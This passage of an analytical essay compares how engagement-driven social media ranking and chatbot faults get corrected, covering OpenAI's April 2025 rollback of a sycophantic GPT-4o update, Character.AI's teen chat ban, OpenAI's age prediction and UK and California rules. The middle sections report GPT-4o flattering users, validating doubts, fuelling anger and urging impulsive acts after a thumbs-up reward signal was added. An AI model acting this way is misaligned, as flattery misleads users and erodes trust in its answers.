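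Eating disorders were harder to trace to ranking than the spread of bad posts was. Facebook's staff could connect that spread to reshares because they could change the weight given to reshares and watch what happened. An eating disorder develops over months and has many causes, and even Meta's study of teenagers who felt bad about their bodies couldn't establish whether the posts were to blame. Outsiders had even less evidence. A company could therefore truthfully say that nobody had proved its ranking was responsible, even though it held most of the data that might have settled the question.

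Platforms have a mixed record of correcting engagement-driven ranking itself. YouTube's 2012 switch and Facebook's cut to the reshare weight were real corrections, but both companies still ranked by engagement, and Facebook's managers resisted fixes that reduced engagement.

After 2021, governments mostly responded to the failure with age limits, filters and default settings, which didn't correct its cause. The Commission's case against TikTok is the clearest attempt to change the ranking objective. It came eight years after Zuckerberg's note, and the Commission hasn't reached a final decision.

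### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering model

Chatbots are also trained toward an objective. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one stage of this training. The model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves, much as the weights in a ranking formula shape a feed.

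In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

An example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can do this even if nobody wants a flattering chatbot. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while 50% of users would give the frank reply a thumbs-up and 80% would give the flattering one a thumbs-up. If the thumbs-up rate has a weight of 0.5, the frank reply scores 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05 and the flattering one scores 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00, so training still favours the frank reply. With a weight of 1, the flattering reply scores higher, at 1.40 to 1.30.

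OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI was able to go back to an earlier version before it had established the cause because it had a recent one without the fault. Its 2 May account gave only an early assessment that several changes, including the thumbs signal, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Going back also undid the change in training for every user, adults included, which made it much closer to an objective-level correction than a filter on flattering replies would have been.

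In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques to steer models away from sycophancy. In the later account, it added that it would test for sycophancy before future launches and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. It didn't promise to stop using thumbs ratings, which it considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

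The episode supports iterative deployment less than it first appears to. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. Acting on the testers' doubts could have stopped the update before it reached a service with 500 million weekly users. Facebook's short experiments could mislead in the same way as OpenAI's small user trial.

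### Age limits on chatbots

Other worries about chatbots have mostly led to rules about age. Ofcom reports in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that eight in ten British children now use chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, and that some in both groups use them for companionship.

Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, went furthest. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce a new system to determine users' ages. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said regulators had asked how such chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

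If a 15-year-old is harmed by her attachment to a chatbot character, removing the character's most harmful messages won't be enough. Character.AI ended chats with its characters for minors but kept them for adults.

In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, said the age limit was the only time in 30 years of litigation that he had seen a company take responsibility in this way. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, a group that supports such lawsuits, said the limit "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", because the same products can manipulate adults. Bergman was judging how the company had treated children, while Jain was judging the product.

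OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT but gave them a more restricted version. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age they gave, how old their account is, and when and how they use ChatGPT. If the user is probably under 18, or if OpenAI isn't confident of their age, ChatGPT limits material such as depictions of self-harm, romantic role play and advice that promotes unhealthy dieting. An adult mistaken for a teenager can restore full access with a selfie.

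These are mainly age-based content restrictions. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also says the company shows no advertisements in accounts it has moved to the teenage version, so it earns no advertising revenue from keeping those users talking. But age prediction can also let OpenAI loosen restrictions for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI had already said it would give adults some of the restricted content, and needed to know users' ages first.

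The British government plans a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots and limits on similar features in other chatbots, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). A month later, the department's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) added compulsory breaks for all under-18s, with experts still to advise on their length and frequency. In the consultation, 59% of 16- to 21-year-olds wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. A break interrupts such a conversation, but the chatbot can go back to encouraging the child to keep talking as soon as the break ends.

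California has come closer to regulating what the chatbot does. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a law the governor signed in September 2026 requires companies to take measures to stop companion chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, and to undergo independent child-safety audits. The law also limits children by default to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. The rule on emotional reliance could require a company to train its model differently, but only for the version that children use.

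### Why the flattery went so quickly

ChatGPT's flattery was easy to see because a user could find it in a single reply and remember that the chatbot had been less gushing the week before. The fault in a feed often lies in repetition, which only the user watching it sees. Dependence on a chatbot is also hard to see in a single reply. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) links cases of delusion, emotional dependence and suicide especially to sustained, longer-term use. A few days of monitoring after a launch would probably miss such cases.

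The repair was probably cheap too, because OpenAI was returning to a version that people had used until that week, whereas replacing engagement ranking could be expensive. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because Character.AI imposed an age limit that affected about 10% of its 20 million users. The company was facing lawsuits, and it could end open-ended chats with teenagers without redesigning the product that the other 90% used.

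Courts can make it more expensive to leave a fault alone. Another of California's September laws applies to social media platforms with annual revenue above $100 million. If a platform's carelessness injures a child, it can owe the greater of three times the child's actual damages or $5,000 per violation (up to $1 million per child). Such a law doesn't dictate how the company ranks posts, but it gives managers a reason to accept some loss of engagement.

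Technical difficulty explains very little of the difference. OpenAI restored its old model in about a day, and Instagram can change the terms in its ranking formula within hours. Each company decides what its system optimizes for, while parents and legislators can more easily control who uses the product. Outside pressure therefore tends to produce age limits, even when the concern is the design. OpenAI also had an earlier model to go back to, whereas a platform that has ranked by engagement for a decade would have to build and test something new.

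### Is slow correction good enough?

Defenders of gradual release can argue that slow correction still counts. Meta now uses survey answers to rank videos, and European regulators have worked out which signals they object to. Both steps would have been hard to plan before anyone had used a large social network.

They can also argue that people learned from the experience with social media feeds. When OpenAI launched Sora, an app for sharing AI-generated videos, it said it was worried about "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation" (O'Brien, 2025). Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised on his blog to try to fix missteps "very quickly" (Altman, 2025). Social media companies gave no such warning when they began ranking by engagement, but a warning completes only the first of the three steps.

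Legislators have also been quicker. American states introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and enacted 16, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. Acting sooner is an improvement only if the laws work. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a US technology think tank, argues that many of these bills copy age verification, content restrictions and bans from social media, where they were ineffective. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

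Chatbot makers may have better reasons to fix their products. Many customers pay for a chatbot because they need correct answers, and a model that praises a bad business plan is worth less to them. The company also can't blame another user for what its chatbot wrote. These reasons are weaker for companionship, where a user may pay because the chatbot is agreeable, and weaken further if advertising becomes an important source of income.

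Critics reply that the GPT-4o repair was an easy case because it involved an obvious fault, a recent change and a working older version.

The claim that AI failures get corrected is harder to defend when a fault builds up slowly and keeps people using the product, and the record of correcting such faults in social media feeds is poor.

Later repairs also can't undo the harm done during a delay. Someone who was 13 when Zuckerberg wrote his note in 2018 was 21 when the Commission accused TikTok. There may be even less time to correct newer systems. OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and Altman predicts in *The Gentle Singularity* that technological progress will keep accelerating, though he expresses confidence that people can adapt "to almost anything". If companies replace their models every few months and regulators need eight years to get to the cause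 of a failure, the regulators will be correcting systems that nobody uses any more.

### How far one case can go

The history of social media feeds disproves a simple version of the claim, that noticing a failure reliably leads to its correction. After years of warnings, the largest feeds still mostly maximise engagement. The history also shows that correction can stall after the cause has been traced, when changing it would cost the company money.

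This record can't show how often AI failures get corrected. People study feeds because their failure lasted and rarely study faults that a company fixed in a week, so the best-known cases will make correction look rarer than it is. Feeds are also unusual because they earn money from advertising, users find it hard to leave their friends there, and researchers still dispute the harms. No one knows what feeds would be like without the leaks, lawsuits and laws, though they might be considerably worse.

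A fairer test would be to list the known faults of widely used chatbots, whether or not they became scandals, and record when the company noticed each one, when it found the cause and when it changed the training. The list would need to separate faults that drive users away from faults that keep them talking. Emotional dependence among adults belongs in the second group. Correcting it would probably reduce use, and age limits don't address it.
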